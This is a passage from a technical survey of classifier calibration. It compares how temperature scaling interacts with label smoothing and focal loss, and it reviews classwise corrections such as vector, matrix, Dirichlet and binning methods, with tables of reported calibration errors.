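| Data and network | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
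|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.1752 → 0.0342 (2.1) | 0.0781 → 0.0401 (1.1) | 0.0513 → 0.0197 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.1905 → 0.0443 (2.3) | 0.1102 → 0.0589 (1.1) | 0.0864 → 0.0395 (1.2) |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 0.1533 → 0.0288 (2.2) | 0.0484 → 0.0484 (1.0) | 0.0213 → 0.0213 (1.0) |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.2098 → 0.0427 (2.3) | 0.1289 → 0.0752 (1.2) | 0.0415 → 0.0125 (1.1) |
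| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.0435 → 0.0135 (2.5) | 0.0296 → 0.0167 (0.9) | 0.0148 → 0.0142 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.0441 → 0.0109 (2.8) | 0.0209 → 0.0209 (1.0) | 0.0155 → 0.0102 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.0323 → 0.0092 (2.2) | 0.0426 → 0.0184 (0.8) | 0.0169 → 0.0097 (0.9) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.0452 → 0.0131 (2.4) | 0.0188 → 0.0182 (0.9) | 0.0132 → 0.0126 (0.9) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1532 → 0.0548 (1.4) | 0.1523 → 0.0651 (0.7) | 0.0187 → 0.0187 (1.0) |
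| 20 Newsgroups, text network | 0.1792 → 0.0239 (3.4) | 0.0479 → 0.0254 (1.1) | 0.0867 → 0.0351 (1.5) |
| SST, Tree-LSTM | 0.0737 → 0.0262 (1.8) | 0.0484 → 0.0411 (1.2) | 0.1605 → 0.0178 (0.5) |

Label smoothing had a lower ECE than log loss on 10 of the 11 pairs before temperature scaling, but a higher ECE on all 11 afterward. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, for example, the order reversed because scaling cut ECE by four fifths with log loss but by less than half with label smoothing.

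Temperature scaling greatly reduced focal loss's advantage over log loss but did not remove it. Focal loss's average ECE over the 11 pairs was 0.070 lower before scaling and 0.008 lower afterwards. Most of the remaining advantage came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On the four CIFAR-10 networks, both losses averaged 0.0117 after scaling. In Komisarenko and Kull's later ResNet-50 results, given in the previous section, focal loss with γ = 3 also beat log loss after scaling on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

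On SST, this overcorrection gave focal loss the highest ECE of the three before temperature scaling, more than twice that of log loss. After scaling with T = 0.5, it had the lowest ECE, so training with focal loss did not remove the need for scaling here.

Mukhoti and colleagues chose T by trying values up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one with the lowest ECE on validation data. They found that this gave the competing methods better results than minimising log loss. Because ECE uses only the confidence of the predicted class, the comparison doesn't cover the other probabilities. For the smoothed Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100, the search left T at 1 even though the test ECE was 0.048. The network's overall confidence was about right, so the error had to come from how its confidence varied between predictions.

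### The opposing results of 2021

In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang argued that training methods which restrain confidence make a network harder to recalibrate. They trained a ResNet-32 on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, five times with each loss. They then applied either temperature scaling or histogram binning, which grouped the predicted class's confidence into 15 equal-width bins.

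| Data | Log loss, scaled | Label smoothing, scaled | Focal loss, scaled | Log loss, binned | Label smoothing, binned | Focal loss, binned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.0072 | 0.0135 | 0.0080 | 0.0068 | 0.0070 | 0.0096 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0095 | 0.0254 | 0.0139 | 0.0074 | 0.0094 | 0.0165 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0135 | 0.0137 | 0.0214 | 0.0127 | 0.0201 | 0.0183 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.0311 | 0.0522 | 0.0377 | 0.0252 | 0.0267 | 0.0316 |

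Before any correction, log loss had a higher ECE than label smoothing and focal loss on all four datasets. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 0.195, compared with 0.023 for both alternatives. After either temperature scaling or histogram binning, log loss had the lowest ECE of the three on every dataset, although its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling was only 0.0002. Wang and colleagues also tested a penalty on large logits, which had a lower ECE than log loss on 20 Newsgroups after temperature scaling.

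The two studies agree about label smoothing but not about focal loss. One reason is that Wang and colleagues chose the α and γ that gave the lowest test ECE before temperature scaling, and these values could be too high for a network that would be scaled anyway. With γ = 5, focal loss reduced accuracy from 64.6 to 60.4 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9 to 59.2 per cent on 20 Newsgroups. When Wang and colleagues varied γ, focal loss with γ = 1 gave the best scaled result on 20 Newsgroups.

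After temperature scaling, the log-loss network of Wang and colleagues had an ECE of 0.0135 on CIFAR-100, while those of Mukhoti and colleagues had ECEs between 0.0288 and 0.0443. The two studies' focal-loss results overlap. Focal loss therefore seems to help after scaling mainly when a single temperature leaves a lot of calibration error in the log-loss network. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-32 was smaller and less accurate than Mukhoti and colleagues' networks, and it may have overfitted less, but neither study tested this explanation.

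Restraining confidence may make recalibration harder, so Wang and colleagues proposed the inverse focal loss to test whether encouraging confidence makes it easier. The loss made networks more overconfident in most cases, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than log loss on both CIFAR datasets. It did not help on SVHN, and large values of its exponent reduced accuracy on 20 Newsgroups. AdaFocal later adopted the inverse focal loss.

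### What a temperature cannot restore

Temperature scaling can undo a uniform shrinking of the logits. If training with label smoothing only divided every logit by four, a temperature of 0.25 would restore them. Recalibration becomes harder when training compresses some logits more than others.

Suppose half of a two-class network's predictions are easy and right 98 per cent of the time, and the other half are hard and right 73 per cent of the time. After training on log loss, the gap between its two logits is 12 on the easy inputs and 3 on the hard ones. Its confidences are almost 1 and 0.95, so the ECE is 0.12. With T = 3, the confidences become 0.98 and 0.73, which match its accuracy on each group.

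A smoothed version of the network might have gaps of 2.2 and 1.5. Its confidences are 0.90 and 0.82, which average 0.86, almost exactly the overall accuracy. The ECE is 0.08, lower than the unscaled log-loss network's. But no temperature reduces it further, because confidence is too low on the easy predictions and too high on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues found this kind of error on CIFAR-10, where the smoothed network remained overconfident on its least certain predictions after scaling.

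Histogram binning could still correct the smoothed network in this example by changing 0.90 to 0.98 and 0.82 to 0.73. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that binning could repair much of the damage there too, since it reduced the ECE with label smoothing to 0.0094, close to the 0.0074 with log loss.

If the network gave the easy and hard inputs the same logits, no correction to the logits could separate them. Assigning them all the best single probability, 0.855, would bring the ECE to zero but raise the expected squared error from 0.108 to 0.124.

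Wang and colleagues looked for such a loss by recording when each training image was "learned", meaning the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly. Networks usually learn easy images first. With log loss, the top logits covered a wide range and partly distinguished images learned early from those learned late. With label smoothing, the top logits lay close together regardless of when the network learned the image.

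During training, Wang and colleagues also tracked the lowest ECE that any temperature could achieve on the test data. With label smoothing, this value began to rise after about 10 epochs on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and it rose earlier and further when α was larger. They suggest that the network then begins to fit hard images while smoothing limits its confidence on easy ones, so its confidence on the two groups becomes more similar.

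### Effects on refinement

In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) measured how well confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones. The table gives the percentage chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Data and network | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
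|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 90.9 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 93.8 | 73.5 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 92.1 | 73.6 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 85.7 | 82.0 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 87.1 | 81.4 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

Label smoothing did far more harm than focal loss on the CIFAR datasets, while both did a little harm on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on ImageNet to weaker overfitting. Their ordinary network correctly classified about 77 per cent of its training images on ImageNet and over 99 per cent on the CIFAR datasets.

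Temperature scaling can repair little of this damage, which fits the earlier results on selective classification under label smoothing. Logit normalisation may repair some of it.

Singh and colleagues also derive a link between ECE and this separation score, but the derivation is less convincing than their measurements. It replaces the network's accuracy with a formula for the average accuracy of a different task, sorting right answers from wrong ones with a confidence threshold. For the ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy is about 95 per cent, the formula gives 0.54.

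The problem extends beyond these two losses. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024) found that most methods meant to improve confidence estimates made misclassified cases harder to detect.

### Neural collapse under label smoothing

In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) use neural collapse to explain why label smoothing gives poor results after temperature scaling. Neural collapse appears when training continues long after a network has fitted its data. The features of each class shrink towards their average, and the class averages move to equal distances from one another. Müller and colleagues' plots show this pattern for three classes, with tight clusters at the corners of a triangle.

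To study this late stage, they trained networks for 800 epochs without data augmentation. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. With α = 0.05, both parts of the collapse happened faster and went further than with log loss. The next table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling.

| Data | Log loss | Label smoothing |
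|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0513 → 0.0141 (T = 1.4) | 0.0378 → 0.0189 (T = 0.9) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0989 → 0.0556 (T = 1.3) | 0.0673 → 0.0652 (T = 1.1) |
| STL-10 | 0.1051 → 0.0130 (T = 1.5) | 0.1251 → 0.0212 (T = 0.6) |

After scaling, label smoothing again had the higher ECE on every dataset. Including the results of Mukhoti and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, it had the higher ECE in all 18 comparisons, although some differences were tiny. On STL-10, smoothing also made calibration worse before scaling. The best temperature there was only 0.6, which indicates that smoothing had made the logits too small.

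Guo, Ross and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the tight clusters. When the network misclassifies a new image, the image's features often lie close to the centre of the wrong class, so its confidence resembles that of a correct prediction. They saw these features tighten during a CIFAR-10 run, as the loss on misclassified test images and the ECE rose after epoch 350. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the size of the logits can change over the same period.

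Their mathematical analysis separates the size of the logits from the tightness of the clusters. It uses a simplified model in which training can choose every image's features freely, subject to a penalty on large features and weights. For N training images divided equally among K classes, their solution implies that the best-fitting gap between the true class's logit and each of the others is

ln(1 + K(1 − s)/s), with s = α + λ√(KN),

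where λ is the strength of the penalty. This is the gap given earlier for label smoothing, with α replaced by s. In the model, a stronger penalty therefore shrinks the logits in the same way as more smoothing. Temperature scaling can reverse that shrinkage, but it cannot spread out clusters that have become too tight.

### Refine, then calibrate

If temperature scaling will correct the overall confidence afterwards, training can aim to improve refinement. Berta and colleagues use this idea to decide when to stop training. They keep the version of a network with the lowest refinement error, rather than the one with the lowest validation log loss as engineers usually do, and correct the calibration error afterwards.

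Estimating refinement error by searching over all functions of the outputs would overfit the validation data, so the method searches only over temperatures. After each epoch, it fits T on the validation set and records the log loss after scaling. When training ends, it keeps the network from the epoch with the lowest recorded loss, together with that epoch's temperature. The network's loss without scaling may be higher at that epoch than at an earlier one.

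Suppose validation log loss is 0.50 at epoch 40 and 0.58 at epoch 80, but the best temperature for each epoch reduces these losses to 0.47 and 0.43. The usual rule compares losses before scaling and keeps epoch 40, while the new rule compares them after scaling and keeps epoch 80.

Fitting and evaluating the temperature T on the same validation examples makes the estimate slightly optimistic. On tabular data, this still worked as well as cross-validation, which fits T on some examples and tests it on others. This may be because T is only one number.

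Berta and colleagues use a two-class model, where the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, to show why refinement error and calibration error can reach their minimums separately. A linear classifier's refinement error depends only on the direction of its weights, which determines how well the classifier separates the classes. Its calibration error also depends on the size of the weights, which determines its confidence. Temperature scaling changes the size but not the direction, so in this model it removes all the calibration error. They also prove that in large logistic regression problems, the amount of regularisation that minimises one error need not minimise the other.

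They tested the rule by training each image network ten times for 300 epochs. The table gives the average test log loss after temperature scaling for each of three stopping rules.

| Data and network | Lowest log loss | Highest accuracy | Lowest log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
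| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| SVHN, Wide-ResNet | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The new rule lowered the loss by about 3 per cent on CIFAR-100, by 2 to 4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on SVHN. It also reduced the ECE on CIFAR-100 from about 0.02 to 0.016. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed elsewhere. Stopping at the lowest Brier score, which requires no fitting during training, worked as well as the new rule for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but did worse on CIFAR-100.

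Berta and colleagues also tried the rule on 196 tabular datasets, with boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. Results on small datasets were noisy, but the advantage became clear at about 10,000 examples, 1,600 of them used for validation. Stopping at the highest accuracy often gave a poor log loss on these tasks, even after scaling.

These experiments show a way to avoid the higher error rate that Mukhoti and colleagues found when they stopped ordinary training at the lowest ECE. They compared stopping rules, not training losses, so they do not show whether focal loss would improve the result further.

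### Larger models and later work

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues had already found in *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) that the best network before correction was often not the best afterwards. The effect was strongest when many training labels were wrong. On a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40 per cent incorrect labels, the best temperature kept rising during training, which means the network became steadily more overconfident. Temperature scaling brought the loss and error curves closer together, so one epoch could do well on both.

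When the approach was extended to a language model being trained to follow instructions, choosing the model by its performance after correction improved its score on MMLU, a test of exam questions, more than 1.5 times as much as choosing it by its performance before correction. However, the correction combined temperature scaling with averaging a network's weights over training and averaging the outputs of several networks. Temperature scaling cannot change a given model's answers, so much of the gain may come from the averaging.

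*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) compares a correction called SMART with several training methods for larger image models on ImageNet. SMART reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 0.0365 to 0.0052 and that of a ViT from 0.0562 to 0.0048. Training with the uncertainty-weighted gradients described in the section on focal loss gave 0.0135 for the ResNet but 0.0629 for the ViT, which was worse than ordinary training. MDCA, another calibration loss, raised the ViT's ECE to 0.1079.

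This comparison shows that a correction can do better than changing the loss, but not whether the two work well together. In another of the study's tests, SMART consistently lowered the ECE of networks trained with label smoothing and focal loss, so neither loss had made correction unnecessary.

Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, also put refinement first but change the training itself. Their method, RefCal, first trains the features so that images of the same class lie close together and different classes lie far apart. It then freezes the features and trains a classifier on them with a calibration loss. They argue that calibration and refinement must conflict only when the total error is fixed, so a method that lowers the total can improve both.

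With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, adding the refinement stage to label smoothing reduced the ECE from 0.110 to 0.092 and raised accuracy from 74.7 to 75.8 per cent. But adding it to mixup raised the ECE from 0.055 to 0.270. The comparison with temperature scaling is hard to interpret. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, accuracy was 45.4 per cent with scaling and 47.6 per cent without it. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so the two figures must come from different networks.

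Two other studies from 2026 fit the correction during training rather than afterwards. *Calibration in One Go* uses bilevel optimisation, in which one fitting problem is nested inside another, and can combine it with ordinary log loss or a calibration loss. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* applies a similar idea to language models by adjusting the temperature and the model's parameters together. The goal is a model of similar quality for which one temperature works across several datasets, whereas refine-then-calibrate uses whatever temperature suits the best-refined model.

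## Calibration for individual output categories

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be badly calibrated on individual classes. In the introduction's example, a classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, but 90 per cent of its cat answers and 70 per cent of its dog answers are right. The ECE is zero, although confidence is 0.10 too low for cats and 0.10 too high for dogs.

Temperature scaling cannot correct these errors. If cat and dog are the only classes, every answer has the same gap of ln 4, or 1.386, between its logits, so any temperature gives every answer the same confidence. If that confidence is between 0.7 and 0.9, the two errors still average 0.10, and outside that range they average more. Correcting both errors requires a shift towards cats. Platt scaling can do this by multiplying the log-odds of cat against dog by 1.10 and adding 0.67, which gives the correct confidences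 of 0.9 for cat and 0.7 for dog.

### Calibration within each predicted class

Gupta and Ramdas argue that pooled calibration is of little use to the person who receives a prediction. A patient told that she has a certain disease with probability 0.6 wants to know what fraction of patients given the same diagnosis and probability have that disease. Pooled calibration instead averages over everyone given a probability of 0.6 for any disease. In their example, two equally common diagnoses both have a confidence of 0.6, but one is correct 20 per cent of the time and the other is always correct. The pooled ECE is therefore zero, although every patient's probability is wrong by 0.4.

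They therefore require confidence to match accuracy within each predicted class:

P(Y = Ŷ | Ŷ = k, P̂ = p) = p for all k and p.

They call this top-label calibration, but others use that name for the weaker pooled requirement. The corresponding error, the within-class ECE, measures the gaps separately for each predicted class and then averages them over all predictions. It is never lower than the pooled ECE. Unlike both of these requirements, classwise calibration also covers the probabilities of classes the network did not predict.

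Gupta and Ramdas found such errors in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence almost equalled accuracy overall, but accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and 0.9 for another. These two figures come from few images, since only about 800 of the 10,000 test images had a confidence below 0.9. The evidence is stronger for the most confident predictions, where the gap between average confidence and accuracy was about 0.01 for all classes together but about 0.05 for one class. The network predicted that class on roughly 800 images, so chance alone would typically cause a gap of only about 0.01.

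Across four networks, the within-class ECE was often two to three times the pooled ECE. Part of the difference is probably sampling error, because dividing each bin among ten classes leaves fewer images in each group.

### What a single temperature leaves uncorrected

Classwise errors can also remain after temperature scaling. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues tested for them in *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) by drawing sets of artificial labels from a network's own probabilities. The network is perfectly calibrated on these labels, so any ECE comes from chance. If the ECE is higher on the real labels than on almost all the artificial sets, the network is miscalibrated.

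After temperature scaling, a DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100 passed this test for pooled ECE, with 82 per cent of the artificial sets having a higher ECE than the real labels. It failed for classwise ECE, where almost none of the artificial sets had a higher value. Of 15 temperature-scaled networks, eight passed the pooled test at the 1 per cent level and three passed the classwise test. None of the more flexible corrections passed the classwise test on more than five networks.

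The next table shows the classwise errors. The figures appear to be sums over the classes, although the paper's formula is an average. Vector and matrix scaling, explained below, can treat each class differently.

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
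| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 0.473 | 0.385 | 0.203 | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.416 | 0.201 | 0.194 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 0.470 | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.191 |
| SVHN, ResNet-152 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

A single temperature removed more than half of the classwise error on most of the deeper networks, because their overconfidence affected all the classes. On CIFAR-10, however, temperature scaling reduced the pooled ECE of LeNet-5, an older and less accurate design, from 0.052 to 0.017 but barely changed its classwise error. Vector scaling cut that classwise error by 71 per cent and lowered the network's error rate from 27.3 to 25.5 per cent.

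These results fit Guo and colleagues' earlier finding that vector scaling gave image networks nearly equal scale factors. Kull and colleagues likewise found that their most flexible correction was very close to temperature scaling on many deep networks. But classwise errors can remain even when the scale factors are equal. In the cat and dog example, both classes need a factor of 1.10 and differ only in the added constant.

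Temperature scaling can even increase classwise error. Kull and colleagues applied it to AdaBoost, an ensemble of simple decision trees, to sort cars into four ratings. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of one rating but worsened the other three, raising the classwise error from 0.29 to 0.32. Their own correction lowered it to 0.18.

### A temperature for each class

The smallest extension of temperature scaling fits a separate temperature for each class. In the cat and dog example, a temperature of 0.63 for cat answers and 1.64 for dog answers would correct both confidences. Frenkel and Goldberger (2021), in *Network Calibration by Class-based Temperature Scaling*, found that calibration error differed between classes and proposed such a method. They reported better calibration than earlier methods on various image datasets, almost always without losing accuracy.

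*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives a simple method with one temperature per class. The method divides all of an input's logits by the temperature of the predicted class, which leaves the prediction unchanged. It chooses each temperature so that average confidence equals accuracy on the validation data for that class. This corrects each class's average error, but a class can still have overconfident and underconfident predictions that cancel out in the average.

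Each temperature now depends on far fewer examples. With 100 classes and 5,000 calibration images, a network predicts each class about 50 times. If its true accuracy on a class is 0.8, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 0.057, and that error carries over to the fitted confidence. The problem is worse for rare classes. If the network predicts a class only five times, there is a 33 per cent chance that all five predictions are right, in which case the fitted temperature is zero.

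One remedy is to limit how far the temperatures can differ between classes. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) combines a shared temperature with class-specific deviations. It proves a guarantee for test data, which weakens gradually as the allowed deviations grow.

### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

Vector scaling gives each class k its own scale factor v_k and constant b_k, so the logit z_k becomes v_k z_k + b_k. Adding a positive constant to one class's logit makes that class more probable on every input. For example, halving the logits (4, 2, 0) and adding 1 to the third gives (2, 1, 1). The third class then has a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.09 from temperature scaling with T = 2.

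Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix, so each new logit can depend on all the old ones. It can therefore correct confusions between particular pairs of classes. Kull and colleagues introduced Dirichlet scaling, which applies the same formula to the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the logits. They derived it by assuming that the probabilities the network gives to examples of each class follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. The method does not need this assumption to hold exactly.

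In one network trained on house numbers, the fitted Dirichlet correction raised the probability of the digit 2 whenever the network gave a high probability to 8. This led to 26 fewer confusions between the two digits.

| Correction | Number of parameters | With 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 |
| One temperature per class | K | 100 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 200 |
| Matrix or Dirichlet scaling | K(K + 1) | 10,100 |
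| Quadratic scaling for K classes | K³ + K² + K | 1,010,100 |

The last row comes from a theoretical result by Berta and colleagues, who extended their two-class analysis to a simple classifier whose logits are normally distributed within each class. The exact correction is then quadratic in the logits, and matrix scaling is enough only if the logits vary in the same way in every class. They left the quadratic version untested because of its size.

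Kull and colleagues found that matrix scaling usually had a lower log loss than Dirichlet scaling, though the difference was below 1 per cent on average. They attribute it to information that the softmax removes from the logits. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that fitting on logarithms of probabilities was never significantly worse than fitting on the original logits, so users of services that return only probabilities lose little.

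### Why the larger corrections overfit

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) likens matrix scaling to an additional fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. Engineers train the rest of the network on tens of thousands of images or more but often fit this layer on only 5,000. With 100 classes, the layer has about 10,000 parameters, or about two for every calibration image.

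A matrix with this many free parameters can fit accidental patterns in the calibration set. If it classifies every calibration image correctly, enlarging its weights keeps lowering the calibration loss, but it also makes mistakes on new images more confident, which greatly increases the log loss on those images. The next table shows how much each correction changed the log loss of networks on CIFAR-100, according to Berta and colleagues. Structured matrix scaling is their penalised version of matrix scaling.

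| Network | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling, no penalty | Dirichlet scaling | Structured matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | −0.961 | +28.982 | +1.075 | −0.970 |
| LeNet-5 | −0.134 | +8.204 | +0.166 | −0.273 |
| ResNet-110 | −0.602 | +35.361 | +0.400 | −0.608 |
| Wide-ResNet | −0.858 | +25.516 | +0.540 | −0.869 |

A network that gave every true class a probability of about one in ten trillion would have an average log loss of 30. On CIFAR-10, where the matrix has only 110 parameters, unpenalised matrix scaling did almost as well as temperature scaling on most networks, and better on LeNet-5. Even vector scaling can overfit when there are enough classes. On ImageNet, it raised the log loss of a DenseNet-161 by 0.007, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.035.

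### Penalising the extra parameters

Guo and colleagues had concluded that a correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set even with a penalty on its weights. Kull and colleagues disputed this. They penalised the squares of the matrix's off-diagonal entries, which connect different classes, and applied a separate penalty to the squares of the constants. They left the diagonal entries, which scale the individual classes, unpenalised. They chose the strength of both penalties by cross-validation.

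With these penalties, matrix scaling had a lower log loss than temperature scaling on most of 14 networks. To see whether the connections between classes mattered, Kull and colleagues set them to zero after fitting. The log loss changed by less than 0.0001 on six networks but became significantly worse on the other eight. Matrix scaling also beat vector scaling on those eight, and did so again when they retrained seven of the networks on new splits of the data.

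Structured matrix scaling adjusts the penalties to the number of classes and the amount of data. It applies temperature scaling first, so that a given penalty has a similar effect on confident and unconfident networks. It then fits a matrix

W = I + diag(v) + M,

where I leaves the logits unchanged, v adjusts the scale factor of each class, and M contains only off-diagonal entries. To the log loss it adds

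λ_v (K^ρ / n^τ) ‖v‖ + λ_M ((K(K − 1))^ρ / n^τ) ‖M‖ + λ_b (K^ρ / n^τ) ‖b‖,

where n is the size of the calibration set, ‖·‖ measures the overall size of a group of parameters, and the λs, ρ and τ set the strength of the penalties.

If all these settings equal 1, 100 classes and 5,000 calibration images give a multiplier of 0.02 for the scale factors and constants, and 1.98 for the connections between classes. The connections therefore stay close to zero unless the data strongly support them. With 50,000 images, each multiplier is a tenth as large. With very little data, the penalties keep v, M and b near zero, which leaves only the initial temperature scaling.

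The default settings worked well on both tabular data and images. In 1,365 tabular experiments, structured matrix scaling lowered log loss by 0.0210 on average, compared with 0.0174 for a penalised vector version and 0.0148 for temperature scaling. It was the only method significantly better than every other one across the 65 datasets. On CIFAR-100, its advantage over temperature scaling was large for LeNet-5 but at most 0.03 for the deeper networks.

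The comparison with Dirichlet scaling is less clear. In the tabular experiments, Berta and colleagues ran Dirichlet scaling with a single default penalty, although its inventors recommend tuning the penalty. When Kull and colleagues tuned their penalties for a DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, Dirichlet scaling reached a log loss of 1.059, almost the same as temperature scaling's 1.057.

### Binning within each predicted class

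Gupta and Ramdas use histogram binning to correct confidence within each predicted class. They group the calibration examples by predicted class, divide each group by confidence into bins with equal numbers of examples, and calculate the share of correct predictions in each bin. If the classifier then predicts "cat" with confidence 0.93, the method replaces 0.93 with the share from the cat bin that covers that value. The earlier guarantee for two-class binning also applies here with little change.

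They tested the method on networks that Mukhoti and colleagues had trained to minimize the Brier score. These networks were already fairly well calibrated. The table gives the range of within-class ECE across four networks, computed with 15 bins per class.

| Correction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023–0.029 | 0.103–0.127 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022–0.027 | 0.103–0.121 |
| Vector scaling | 0.019–0.021 | 0.100–0.115 |
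| Dirichlet scaling | 0.019–0.021 | 0.304–0.353 |
| Binning within predicted classes | 0.018–0.021 | 0.129–0.145 |
| One-versus-rest binning | 0.012–0.020 | 0.070–0.093 |

On CIFAR-10, binning within predicted classes improved on temperature scaling for all four networks. The advantage was much larger for the worst error in any class and bin, which was 0.07 to 0.11 with binning and 0.23 to 0.77 with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, binning did worse than no correction. Gupta and Ramdas suspect that the network predicted some classes too rarely, but even an average class had only 50 calibration images for its 15 bins, or about three per bin. If a bin's true accuracy is 0.8, the accuracy measured on three images has a standard error of 0.23.

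One recommendation is to fix the number of examples per bin at between 50 and 150 and let the number of bins vary. On CIFAR-100, an average class would then have only one bin, so all its predictions would have the same confidence. Using a single bin reduces sampling error but makes it impossible to tell reliable predictions of a class from doubtful ones.

The rule is more useful when some classes are common and others rare. Gupta and Ramdas applied it to a random forest that sorted plots of land into seven types of forest cover, where the most common type was about 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Of 40,671 calibration examples, only 183 belonged to the rarest class. With 100 examples per bin, that class had a single bin, and its error after correction was similar to that of the most common class. With 50 bins for every class, the error fell for common classes but rose for rare ones.

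### One-versus-rest corrections with many classes

One-versus-rest binning loses accuracy when each class has few positives, and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) makes the same criticism of one-versus-rest corrections in general. Dividing the corrected probabilities by their sum causes further errors. Suppose the correct probability of the top class is 0.90 and the other 999 classes share 0.10. If each of those 999 estimates is 0.0005 too high, the sum rises to about 1.5, and the division lowers the top probability to 0.60. With three classes, the same error in each of the other two would lower it by less than 0.001.

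Gupta and Ramdas found that leaving out this division improved classwise calibration. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the average classwise ECE was 0.0016 without the division, 0.0023 with it and 0.0020 for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.0028, 0.0050 and 0.0042, respectively. Without the division, the rates suit questions about one class at a time, but they do not form a probability distribution over all the classes.

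With few classes, one-versus-rest corrections can compete with those designed for many classes. Kull and colleagues compared six corrections on 21 tabular datasets with 3 to 15 classes, using 11 types of classifier. One-versus-rest isotonic regression had the best average rank for classwise ECE, narrowly ahead of Dirichlet scaling. Dirichlet scaling ranked best on log loss, followed by one-versus-rest beta calibration.

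### How the training methods treat different classes

Label smoothing and focal loss can also affect some classes more than others, even though each uses the same setting for every class. Label smoothing pushes all the wrong classes towards equal probabilities, so classes that closely resemble others lose more useful information than distinctive ones.

Focal loss shifts training towards harder classes. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on images of one class and 0.5 on images of another, focal loss with γ = 3 multiplies the log-loss gradient by a factor that is a hundred times as large for the second class. Confidence on the easier class therefore grows much more slowly than with log loss. This helps if the network would otherwise become overconfident, but it can cause underconfidence if nearly all its predictions for that class are right.

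*Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2023) argues that a single penalty weight for all classes harms a network when some classes are harder to learn or rarer than others. Its method gives each class its own weight in a form of label smoothing and adjusts the weights during training.

Mukhoti and colleagues measured the classwise ECE of the networks in their comparison of training losses. The table shows the class averages before and after temperature scaling, again with α = 0.05 and γ = 3.

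| Data and network | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.0038 → 0.0022 | 0.0023 → 0.0021 | 0.0020 → 0.0020 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.0045 → 0.0023 | 0.0029 → 0.0024 | 0.0020 → 0.0020 |
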